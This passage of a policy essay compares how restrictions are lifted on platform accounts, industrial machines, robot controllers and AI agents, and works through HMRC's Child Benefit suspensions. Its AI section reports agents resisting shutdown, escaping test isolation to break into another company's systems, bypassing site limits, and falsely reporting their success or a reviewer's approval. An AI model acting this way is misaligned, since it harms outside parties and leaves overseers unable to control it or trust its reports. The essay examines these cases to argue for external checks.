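Making the decisions binding would give platforms a strong reason to answer, but it would also make false complaints more profitable. MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and TikTok already consider the system open to abuse, inconsistency and rising costs. The dispute bodies say they see no worrying pattern in their data. That is some reassurance about the current system, but spammers have little to gain while platforms can ignore the decisions.

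The system the Commission first proposed in 2020 had a safeguard against this. It drew on a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which participants played a game that imitated content moderation. Platforms made more accurate decisions when users could take disputes to an outside body whose rulings were binding. Users paid a significant fee to complain, which the platform refunded only if they won. The final law reduced the user's fee to an optional nominal one and made decisions non-binding because experts and policymakers feared a private court system.

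Competition between dispute bodies then removed even the small fees for users, as Sullivan and colleagues explain. Users choose which body hears their case, so a body that charges them loses cases to those that don't. The Appeals Centre announced a €5 fee but never collected it, the Italian body dropped its €10 fee, and Hungary abolished a similar one in March 2026. Sullivan and colleagues, who work with platforms through the industry's Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. The same competition could do more damage if decisions were binding, because users would favour whichever body most often ruled for them.

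A refundable fee would deter spammers only if platforms usually answered. Let F be the fee, V the value of the account to the spammer, and d the probability that the platform misses the deadline. If the spammer wins only when that happens, complaining pays when

dV > (1 − d)F.

With a €10 fee and a platform that misses 5 per cent of deadlines, a spammer gains from appealing only if the account is worth more than €190. If the platform misses 97 per cent, roughly as in the Appeals Centre's account disputes, the account need only be worth about 31 cents, because the spammer nearly always gets the fee back. At the 5 per cent rate, an honest user who wins nine in ten of the appeals the platform answers would lose less than €1 per appeal on average. But having to pay €10 up front could deter some people, and Hungary said it abolished its fee to remove a barrier to access.

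A narrower reform would bind platforms only when they fail to answer. As with a copyright counter-notice, the platform would have to restore the account after the deadline unless it had sent the material or given specific evidence that the case fell outside Article 21. It could close the account again once it sent proof. If platforms answered 95 per cent of 5,000 account disputes, only 250 accounts would reopen by default. If the Appeals Centre's 35 per cent overturn rate applied to those accounts, about 160 of the bans would have been justified, and the platforms could reimpose them. The rule should not cover complaints about posts that platforms left up, because a default would then remove another person's post without anyone having judged it.

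This would address part of the fear of private courts, since the dispute body's view of the rules would still not bind anyone. But Meta could send the post, lose the argument and keep the account closed. The ODS Network proposes that platforms should follow a well-reasoned decision unless they have a compelling reason specific to the case, such as a clear error by the dispute body or a conflicting legal duty. The burden would then move back to the platform, and a regulator would have to decide whether its reason was good enough.

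## The case for safety locks that hold until restart is shown to be safe

A person who loses an account may lose friends or income, and the rules discussed so far all have to weigh that loss. Stopping a factory press does not harm the machine. Its owner loses some production, but a worker who is reaching into the press when it restarts may lose a hand. Engineers therefore keep the machine off until whoever wants to restart it shows that restart is safe.

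The decision formula supports these locks. Suppose a needless hour of downtime costs $500, and restarting the press with someone inside does $5 million of harm. The lock should stay on while the probability of danger exceeds 500/(500 + 5,000,000), or about 1 in 10,000. A supervisor who is 99.9 per cent sure the press is empty should still go and look. Looking takes a minute, so the burden of proof is easy to meet.

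Stopping is not always safe, though this reasoning assumes it is. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) points out that a needless emergency stop on an escalator can injure the riders. An abrupt shutdown of a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. A drone falls if its motors stop in mid-air. Machines like these need a safe fallback for when the lock trips.

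### Rules for restarting a machine

When someone presses an emergency stop, the machine halts and the button stays down. Under IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, resetting the button "shall not restart the machinery but only permit restarting", as quoted in a safety manual from ABB, a maker of industrial control systems. If a worker resets the button while a colleague is still clearing a jam, the machine does not move until someone also gives the start command.

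ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, requires a stop to stay in force until conditions are safe for restarting. If the risk assessment calls for it, a person must also confirm this with a deliberate manual reset. According to the equipment maker Phoenix Contact, that reset requires all the safety functions to be working and must not itself set off any hazard. The control system responds when the operator releases the reset button, so a button jammed or taped down cannot lift the lock. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* adds that the button must be outside the guarded area, so that people cannot reset the machine while standing in its path.

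Maintenance needs a stronger lock, because people may be inside the machine for hours. In the United States, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), a federal workplace safety rule, covers servicing during which an unexpected start-up could injure someone. Workers typically put their own padlocks on the power switch. According to the trade magazine ISHN, generally only the employee who applied a lock may remove it. Before restoring power, workers must check that the machine is intact, that no tools are left in it and that everyone is clear, and they must warn affected employees.

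If a worker goes home and leaves a padlock on, the employer may remove it only under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that the worker has left the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact them, and make sure they know about the removal before they resume work. A similar rule for shipyards, published by FindLaw, also requires a coordinator to approve each removal.

The lockout rule gives the power to lift the restriction to the people whom a wrong restart would hurt. If five people are working on a machine, each puts a padlock on it, and any one of them can keep the machine off by leaving their padlock in place. The standard of proof is very high, but the workers only have to establish a few facts that they can see for themselves. Showing that a restart is safe is much harder for more complex systems.

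### When a simple controller takes over

A drone's main flight software may be fast but too complicated for anyone to prove safe, especially if it uses machine learning. Engineers can pair it with a slower controller they have proved safe and a decision module that switches between the two. This design is called the Simplex architecture, and it is a form of runtime assurance, the practice of checking a system while it runs. In the original Simplex design, the complex controller stayed off after a dangerous command until someone manually re-enabled it, whereas later versions return control to it automatically.

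*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, sets conditions for switching a robot from a fast controller to a safe one and back. The safe controller takes over if any command from the fast controller could take the robot out of the safe region within two checking periods. Suppose a drone flies at up to 5 metres per second and is checked every half-second. It can cover 5 metres in two periods, so the safe controller takes over when a wall is within 5 metres.

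If the module looked only one period ahead, it would step in too late. It would let the drone fly on at 2.6 metres from the wall, and by the next check the drone could be 10 centimetres away. If the module looks two periods ahead, it steps in before the drone is within 2.5 metres of the wall. Real systems also add the machine's braking distance.

The module returns control only when the wall is further away, say more than 8 metres. If it used 5 metres both for taking control and for returning it, the fast controller could regain control at 5.1 metres and lose it half a second later at 2.6. Even a drone flying straight at the wall from just over 8 metres would still be about 5.5 metres away at the next check, so it would keep the fast controller for a full second. The wider margin also allows for errors in the position readings.

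Between 5 and 8 metres, the outcome depends on which controller is already flying the drone. At 6 metres, for example, the fast controller may continue if it has control, but the same evidence is too weak to let it resume if it has lost control.

SOTER's battery rule has an even wider gap between the thresholds for imposing and lifting the restriction. The safe controller lands the drone when the worst possible drain over the next two periods could leave too little charge for a landing. The fast controller regains control only when the battery is more than 85 per cent charged.

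Desai and colleagues also require the drone's designers to prove in advance that the safe controller can bring the drone, within a finite time, to a state where the fast controller can resume, so that the lock can end. This avoids the problem with total locks on bank accounts, which prevent the customer from producing any evidence of good conduct.

In simulation, the drone flew a test course in 10 seconds with the fast controller alone, which could cause collisions, in 24 seconds with the safe controller alone, and in 14 seconds with both. In a longer test of 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres, the safe controllers took control from the fast ones 109 times to avoid a potential failure, and the fast ones were in control more than 96 per cent of the time. But the drone also crashed 34 times. In each crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the safe controller did not run in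 time. Desai and colleagues' proof of safety had assumed guaranteed timing, which the test computer did not provide. They think an operating system that provides it would prevent such crashes.

#### Evidence from a controller that is switched off

A fast controller that has just made a dangerous mistake may well repeat it, even if the drone is now far from any wall. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by retraining the fast controller, a neural network, while a safe controller has control. The network still outputs commands, but the system simulates them instead of carrying them out, and retrains the network with a large penalty for the dangerous ones.

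They tested this on a simulated rover that has to reach a target between obstacles. At top speed, the safe controller takes over if the network's next command would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle, a distance that covers braking and a safety gap. The network regains control at 0.81 metres, far enough to rule out another takeover for the next four steps. Running on its own, the network met the takeover condition in 100 of 1,000 runs before retraining and in 8 after about 71,000 updates. The number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

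For an artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues used a different condition for returning control. The system simulates the network's next ten steps and hands back control only if none of them would trigger a takeover. The safe controller can only turn off the insulin pump, since no controller can reverse an overdose. The researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained network, which on its own reached a state with no safe way back in all 1,000 test runs. After retraining, it did so in none. These results come from simulations, and a patient whose body responds differently from the model could still be at risk.

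Phan and colleagues note that the choice of hand-back condition does not affect safety, as long as it never returns control when a takeover is already due. If the rover regains control too early, the safe controller simply takes over again. Automatic restart therefore suits the rover but not the press, because stopping the press again doesn't help once it has closed on someone's hand. SOTER's 34 crashes show that automatic restart also depends on the second takeover being fast enough.

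### Locks that lift by clock or by trial

Stock exchanges restart trading after a set time, without requiring anyone to prove that it is safe. In the United States, if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close before 3.25 p.m., trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. If it falls 13 per cent before then, trading stops for another 15. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. On 16 March 2020, early in the pandemic, the market reopened after the first pause and still closed about 12 per cent down.

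A timed halt suits a market because nobody could show that prices will not fall further, so a lock that waited for such proof might never lift. The longer a market stays closed, the more it harms people who need to sell, and traders can use even a short pause to check the news and find buyers. A timed lock does not suit a factory press, because a worker inside it could still be there after 15 minutes.

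Software engineers often use a trial instead. When one program depends on another that keeps failing, a component called a circuit breaker stops requests to the failing program. After a set time, the breaker lets a few through. If they succeed, normal traffic resumes, and if they fail, the breaker waits again. Suppose a bank's server goes down while a shop is sending it 1,000 payments a minute. If the breaker tests five payments after each 30-second wait, five customers per wait see a payment fail after a delay, instead of 500. The shop can immediately offer the others another way to pay.

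Five successes are good evidence that the server is no longer down, but weak evidence that it works properly. A server that still fails half of its requests passes the test only 3 per cent of the time, but one that fails a tenth of them passes 59 per cent of the time. A trial is therefore a sensible way to lift a lock when failures are frequent and do little harm. It works badly for an AI agent that deletes the wrong database once in 1,000 tasks, because five tasks without an error would provide almost no information about the risk, and the sixth could destroy the data.

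### Stops for AI agents

Most locks on AI agents work on single actions. AgentSpec, one of the best-known, checks each action against a developer's rules and can block it before it happens. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of actions, such as checking a customer's identity before issuing a refund. In its benchmark tests, agents using Agent-C broke none of the rules and completed at least as much useful work as under existing safeguards.

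Other systems stop an agent because it lacks evidence. A coding agent may be allowed to edit a file but have no good reason to. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a system that checks whether the agent has made the observations that would justify its repair. The agent bears the burden of production, and if observations are missing, the system specifies what to investigate.

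*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) applies a similar rule to a halted agent. The system stops the agent when required information is missing, too uncertain or out of date. It then identifies the smallest set of unresolved facts, gathers more observations or narrows what the agent may do, and reassesses whether the agent has authority to act. If it doesn't, the agent stays halted or the case goes to someone else. Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier when the approved limit expires. However much time passes, the agent can't resume until the system finds a new limit that covers the payment.

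Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave the task in a bad state, for example with money taken out of one account but not yet put into another. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites a proof from 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a program enforces exactly the "safety properties", which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Such a monitor cannot make the agent finish the transfer, but monitors that can also suppress and insert actions can enforce more. An agent's lock therefore needs a way to complete or undo the current step, much as a chemical plant needs an orderly shutdown.

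#### Why the agent should not judge its own lock

An agent often knows most about what it was doing, but if it is trying to finish a task, it has a reason to tell the operator that restart is safe whether or not it is. Perez reviews theoretical work suggesting that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and experiments in which AI models resisted shutdown. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a test meant to keep them apart, and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Agents like these could also corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to release them.

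An agent's report can be wrong even if the agent has no plan to escape. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If an operator lifts 1,000 locks a month based on agents' reports and the same rate applies, about 20 of those reports will be seriously misleading.

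Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three security incidents in which Claude models had been told that their test environment was simulated. When the models saw signs that they were on the real internet, they may have interpreted those signs in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. A model that reasons like this could sincerely report that restart is safe when it isn't.

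The engineering systems do not rely on such reports. SOTER's proof assumes nothing about how the fast controller works, and the pancreas system simulates what the network would do. An AI agent can supply logs, test results and a proposed next step, as long as something outside its control checks them. A second AI model can do some of the checking, but the agents' behavior in Zhang's study shows that the approval must come directly from the reviewer.

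### Who restarted Anthropic's tests, and on what evidence

Anthropic stopped several of its own activities in 2026, and its August account gives unusually specific conditions for restarting them.

| What Anthropic paused | What it put in place before restart | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the environments in which it trains models, for about a month from April | An agreed specification, a new review process, and fresh certification of every repaired environment | Resumed; it had flagged over 10 per cent of environments and reinstated them only once fixed |
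| Internal cybersecurity tests | A monitor that blocks escape attempts in real time, a search of past test records for escapes, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Resumed |
| Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | A commitment by testers to verify isolation, have the model try to escape first under supervision, state the limits in every prompt and monitor each run | Resumed |
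| Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | A similar real-time monitor, and manual review of some environments | Mostly resumed; some waiting for review or a better monitor |

Anthropic mostly asked whether the environment would contain its models if they misbehaved, which is easier to check, rather than waiting for proof that they were harmless. But Anthropic imposed these locks, set the conditions and decided when it had met them, and it had a commercial reason to resume. A factory worker's padlock protects against this conflict of interest, because a manager who wants to restart production cannot remove it at will. Anthropic was planning an independent review by the evaluator METR, but restarted the tests without waiting for it.

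Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems in a safe state, but does not specify the conditions for restarting them.

### Restoring live internet access

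In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken actions on real websites that it should not have, with minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Neither the passage of time nor a simple inspection can show when Anthropic should restore that access.

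Testing alone would require a very large number of runs. If a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 runs, there is a 5 per cent chance that 3,000 test runs will all be clean. So 3,000 clean runs are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If Anthropic then carried out 100,000 runs a month on the live web, that rate would still allow up to 100 harmful actions a month. To lower that limit to one a month by testing alone, Anthropic would need 300,000 clean runs. With a monitor that stops 99 of every 100 harmful actions, it would need only 3,000.

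The tests must also predict how the model behaves in real use. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct. A failed test could therefore keep a lock on an agent that would behave well, and a model that correctly guesses a test's purpose could pass and then behave worse in real use.

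Anthropic's August practices suggest a better standard. Under them, Anthropic keeps cybersecurity tests off the internet by default. If a test of an unreleased model needs access, Anthropic and the outside tester must first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its limits. Applying this standard to the October suspension would mean showing that the monitor stops planted violations on copies of real websites, including attempts to submit forms or get around a paywall. Anthropic could then restore access in steps, starting with permission to read a short list of sites but not submit forms. A team that doesn't need the test results should approve each step.

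Partial access would also produce evidence that a complete ban cannot, since copies of websites never behave exactly like the live web. Waiting does fairly little harm when a test works offline. It does more harm when the test is whether Claude respects limits on real websites, because postponing it may leave customers to discover any problem.

### Needless stops and careless overrides

The main objection to strict locks is that people stop taking them seriously, which can make them much less safe than looser ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A strict lock stops 99 of those and 1,900 harmless ones. Operators find that 19 in 20 alarms are false and begin to approve restarts without looking. If they approve 80 per cent of the dangerous actions, the lock prevents only about 20. A looser lock that stops 80 dangerous and 80 harmless actions would prevent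 72 dangerous ones if operators took its alarms seriously and approved only 10 per cent of the dangerous actions it stopped.

Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. By spring 2026 its monitors were flagging faulty training environments faster than staff could deal with them. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more precise. Stricter criteria alone would only add to the reviewers' work.

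Stops can also keep an agent from finishing its task, because blocking a bad step doesn't show the agent what to do instead. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control agents, reports that even when a system intercepted up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Yet *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed checks can raise the success rate, because some of the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. A lock therefore prevents little useful work when it blocks mistakes of that kind, but a great deal when the agent can't find another way to proceed.

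Better design reduces needless stops. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested a controller for a small electricity grid that takes over only shortly before a violation becomes unavoidable. That requires a good model of the grid, and nobody has an equally good model of what an AI agent might do with a company's email. For agents, it is more practical to block one action while the rest of the task continues, or to let the agent prepare a payment that a person then sends.

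The claim that a stopped machine loses nothing is also less convincing when many people depend on the machine. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Anthropic argued that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block that method. It could do this because it knew which method worried the government. If the order had said only that the models were dangerous, Anthropic, much like Jasmine Ault, would have had nothing specific to answer.

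## How often automated restrictions are wrong

All five views are easier to defend if restrictions are rarely wrong. A good detector does not guarantee that, because the share of mistakes also depends on how common real violations are. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 0.1 per cent, or 10,000, are abusive. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the abusive accounts and flags only 0.5 per cent of the rest:

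0.95 × 10,000 = 9,500 abusive accounts

0.005 × 9,990,000 = 49,950 innocent accounts.

Of the 59,450 accounts the detector flags, only 16 per cent are abusive, and the other 84 per cent are false positives. The platform could still truthfully call the detector 99.5 per cent accurate, because it misclassifies only 50,450 of the 10 million accounts. If abuse were ten times as common, the same detector would flag 95,000 abusive accounts and 49,500 innocent ones, and 66 per cent of its flags would be correct.

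A second check can help almost as much. Suppose 90 per cent of innocent users, but only 10 per cent of abusive ones, have exchanged ordinary messages with the same people for years, and the detector does not already take this into account. If the platform drops the flags on accounts with such a history, 8,550 abusive and 4,995 innocent accounts stay flagged, so 63 per cent of the remaining flags are right.

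Without a second check, what happens to the 49,950 innocent users depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the platform suspends every flagged account at once, and 60 per cent of the innocent users and 10 per cent of the abusive ones object. Suppose also that half of the innocent users who object can prove their innocence, none of the abusive users can fake such proof, and reviewers judge every case they examine correctly.

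| Rule | Cases someone must examine | Innocent users who stay suspended | Abusive accounts that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user must prove the suspension wrong | 30,920 | 34,965 | 0 |
| The platform must justify every suspension | 59,450 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspensions end after 30 days, and the platform renews none | 0 | 49,950 for 30 days, then 0 | 9,500 |
| The platform must justify a suspension if the user objects | 30,920 | 19,980 | 0 |

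A safety lock would demand stronger proof than the rule in the first row, so at least 34,965 innocent users would stay locked out.

Having the platform justify every suspension gives the best results here, but at ten minutes a case it takes about 9,900 hours. It also works only if the platform looks for evidence beyond the flag, because a flag alone makes abuse only 16 per cent likely. If the platform had to show that abuse was more likely than not and relied only on the flag, it would have to restore all 59,450 accounts, including the 9,500 abusive ones.

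Under the decision formula, suspending everyone before investigating is justified only if leaving an abusive account open does more than 5.3 times as much harm as suspending an innocent one. A ratio that high is more plausible for a one-day suspension than for a permanent one.

### The UK's Child Benefit checks

The best-documented real case comes from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, which pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC may not hear from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In 2024, HMRC began comparing claims with travel records from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the public spending watchdog, describes the results.

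HMRC says that staff, not software, decided to open enquiries, suspend payments and end claims, so the scheme was not fully automated. But a computer match picked out the families, and HMRC stopped their payments before hearing from them, so the same questions about proof apply.

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of them for reasons such as a death or an existing enquiry, and another 527 because payroll records suggested that they still had a job in the UK. It then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. HMRC found 2,245 of them (61 per cent) ineligible. It considered the pilot a success, although 39 per cent of the suspensions affected eligible families.

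Because the sample was random, the pilot also gives a rough base rate of ineligibility. HMRC found about 1.1 per cent of the 200,000 claimants ineligible. It did not investigate the 195,738 claimants the travel records had not flagged, so it could not tell how many people living abroad it had missed.

HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025 and had suspended 23,794 claims by October. The experienced compliance staff it had planned to use were not available in time, so temporary staff replaced them. HMRC considered the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process, long after payments had stopped. Only after the rollout had begun did HMRC notice that the travel records now covered five years instead of one.

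Proving eligibility also became harder. The pilot's form had 14 questions, but in the rollout, anyone who had flown to a country in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) received a 14-page letter with 73 questions. It asked for documents such as payslips, a child's birth certificate and letters from a doctor and a school. HMRC believes most of the families received this longer letter.

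Many of the matches were wrong for simple reasons. The travel records included flights people had booked but not taken. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. The records left out ferries and Channel Tunnel trains, so someone who flew out and came back by sea seemed never to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew home to Dublin and crossed the land border. HMRC eventually confirmed 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants as eligible, so 90 per cent of those suspensions were wrong. A senior official told MPs that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few to reveal the problem.

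As complaints reached MPs and the press, HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It ran a simpler payroll check on the suspended claims and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It let other claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without sending documents, and gave people four more weeks to reply. By the end of December, HMRC had settled 93 per cent of the eligible families' cases, but about 1,000 of these families were still waiting. It repaid the missing money, and by April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants.

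HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and found 9,300 ineligible, with about 100 cases still open. By HMRC's count, 61 per cent of the settled suspensions were therefore wrong. If HMRC had run the payroll check first and never suspended those 5,327 claims, the figure would have been about 49 per cent. Dropping the check therefore accounts for roughly half of the gap between the rollout and the pilot.

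HMRC had taken the pilot's results as support for suspending payments before asking questions. Asking first would have meant paying each ineligible family for about another month, while suspending first deprived each eligible family of about a month's money until HMRC repaid it. If those two harms are equal, suspending first makes sense only when more than half of the families are ineligible. In the pilot, 61 per cent were ineligible, and an internal HMRC document forecast 64 per cent for the rollout, but the actual figure was 39 per cent.

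The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that the same document gave another reason for suspending payments first. HMRC expected claimants who lost their payments to get in touch and show that they still qualified, so it was using the restriction to make them produce the evidence.

### Unanswered letters and easier proof

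HMRC's error rate depended heavily on when anyone asked for it. These are Marks's figures for the rollout.

| Date | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Still open | Ineligible share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
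| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

In December the scheme seemed to have been wrong about 92 per cent of the families whose cases had closed. By the end of February the figure had fallen to 59 per cent, because HMRC closed about 9,500 more cases in January and February and found the family ineligible in roughly 8,600 of them, or 91 per cent. Eligible families' cases had tended to close earlier, since those families had a strong reason to answer quickly and the payroll check had cleared thousands of them at once.

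Many of these people may not have replied. In both the pilot and the rollout, HMRC ended the claims of people who never answered. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Marks told MPs in January that about 5,600 cases were still open because the claimants had not responded to letters, phone calls or other contact, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. The committee's chair remarked that HMRC had so far found only 5 per cent of the group to be claiming wrongly. Marks expected the figure to settle between 30 and 50 per cent, largely because of the open cases. The total did fall within that range, but partly because HMRC counted people who had not replied as ineligible.

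Nobody outside HMRC knows how many of the 9,300 "ineligible" claimants were people who did not reply. In February an MP asked what had happened to the open enquiries, by then given as 5,637. Tomlinson (2026) replied for the government in *Child Benefit* that HMRC was still checking its data. Marks's later totals do not separate people who failed to reply from people whose evidence HMRC rejected. If HMRC ended all 5,600 of those claims for lack of a reply, they would make up about 60 per cent of the ineligible group. This estimate is rough, because HMRC later corrected the January figures. It had told MPs that 17,048 claimants were confirmed eligible by the end of December, but the corrected number is 12,800.

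A family's failure to reply is some evidence that it has left the UK, because someone who has moved to Spain may never see a letter sent to an old address in Leeds. But letters also get lost within the UK, and a parent may put off a form with 73 questions until it is too late. If one in ten of the 5,600 families that did not reply still lived in the UK and qualified, the true share of wrong suspensions would be 63 per cent instead of 61. If half of them did, it would be 73 per cent.

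Accepting confirmation by phone, however, probably inflated the count of wrong suspensions. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the threshold of evidence and made it easier for claimants to confirm they were eligible. HMRC considers it the main reason the rollout found a smaller share of ineligible claimants than the pilot. HMRC also says the simplified payroll check was less robust than the original and tended to favour claimants. By April, HMRC had confirmed 8,829 claimants as eligible by means other than that check. If a tenth of them actually lived abroad, the share of wrong suspensions would fall from 61 to about 57 per cent.

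HMRC could therefore have reported a much lower error rate for the same 23,794 suspensions if it had insisted on documents and ended every claim where the claimant didn't reply. Any body that requires people to prove their innocence and counts those who fail as guilty will tend to conclude that its restrictions were right.

#### The 2026 restart

HMRC started opening enquiries again in March 2026, at first only 50 a week. It now gives claimants at least a month to reply before it suspends payments, and another month before it decides whether to end the claim. Staff check payroll records before contacting anyone, although these records do not cover self-employed people. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC no longer pursues people in Northern Ireland over trips to the Republic. It has also cut the standard evidence of residence from four items to two, travel bookings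 and bank statements. Claimants can upload both online.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, finding the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. Marks compares this with the rollout's 39 per cent and concludes that the scheme still finds many ineligible claims. The comparison is premature, because 84 per cent of the new cases were still open. In the rollout, the cases that closed first mostly belonged to eligible families. If that happens again, the final share of ineligible claimants will be well above half, but it will again include an unknown number of people who did not reply.

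The new process reduces the harm of mistakes by more than these percentages show. An eligible family that answers within the first month has to find some documents but loses no money. HMRC could therefore open enquiries into many eligible families without wrongly suspending any payments. Marks did not say how many eligible families miss the first deadline and lose their payments, which is now the useful number.

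### Why appeal reversals are not error rates

Few of those who impose restrictions publish outcomes in this much detail, so people often judge restrictions by how many are overturned on appeal. By February 2026, two years after the Digital Services Act became fully applicable, users in the EU had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, about 30 per cent, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). That percentage covers only the decisions users contested, so it isn't the share of all decisions that platforms get wrong.

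But users choose which decisions to contest. Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong, w the share of wrong decisions that users contest, and r the share of correct decisions that they contest. If every appeal reaches the right result, then

reversal rate = ew / (ew + (1 − e)r).

If users contest correct and wrong decisions equally often, a 30 per cent reversal rate means that 30 per cent of all decisions are wrong. If they are ten times as likely to contest a wrong decision as a correct one, because people who know they broke a rule rarely bother, only about 4 per cent are wrong. The error rate can also exceed the reversal rate. If spammers contest everything by script while ordinary users give up, so that users contest wrong decisions half as often as correct ones, about 46 per cent are wrong.

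The assumption that appeals reach the right result is also doubtful, because reviewers can make mistakes. A platform may restore a borderline post to avoid spending time on a dispute. The reversal rate also depends on what users can submit. Once Meta lets people in the EU attach files to their appeals, it may reverse more decisions even if its first decisions are no worse. The 165 million decisions include removed posts, reduced visibility and closed accounts, so the average is weak evidence about account bans.

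The total is still useful as a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. Unless many of the reversals were themselves mistakes, platforms made tens of millions of wrong decisions in Europe, plus any that nobody contested. The Child Benefit pilot also provides a minimum. The Detail reports that about 14 per cent of the claimants whom HMRC found ineligible later won on appeal. This is a share of all the findings, including those nobody appealed, so if the appeals were decided correctly, at least that share of the findings was wrong. Any eligible people who never appealed would raise it.

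### What a random audit would add

Auditing a random sample of cases avoids guessing who appeals and why. In the example of the 59,450 flagged accounts, the platform could pick 1,000 at random, whether or not the users had objected, and have someone investigate each one. At ten minutes a case, this would take 167 hours and estimate the share of false positives to within about two percentage points. Repeating the audit every few months would show whether a change to the detector had made it better or worse, which appeals cannot show if the mix of people who appeal also changes. To catch a problem like the one in Northern Ireland, the auditor should draw extra cases from small groups, because a sample of 1,000 may contain only a few dozen cases from such a group.

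Finding the abusive accounts that the detector missed is much harder. Only 500 of the 9.94 million unflagged accounts are abusive, or about one in 20,000, so a random sample of 1,000 has roughly a 5 per cent chance of containing even one. An auditor would do better to draw most of the sample from accounts that the detector came close to flagging, and then correct the estimate for that oversampling.

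HMRC would need one sample of the people who never replied and another of those who confirmed their eligibility by phone. An investigator could try to reach the first group through their children's schools, and ask the second for the documents that HMRC had let them skip. Nobody should lose money merely for being sampled.

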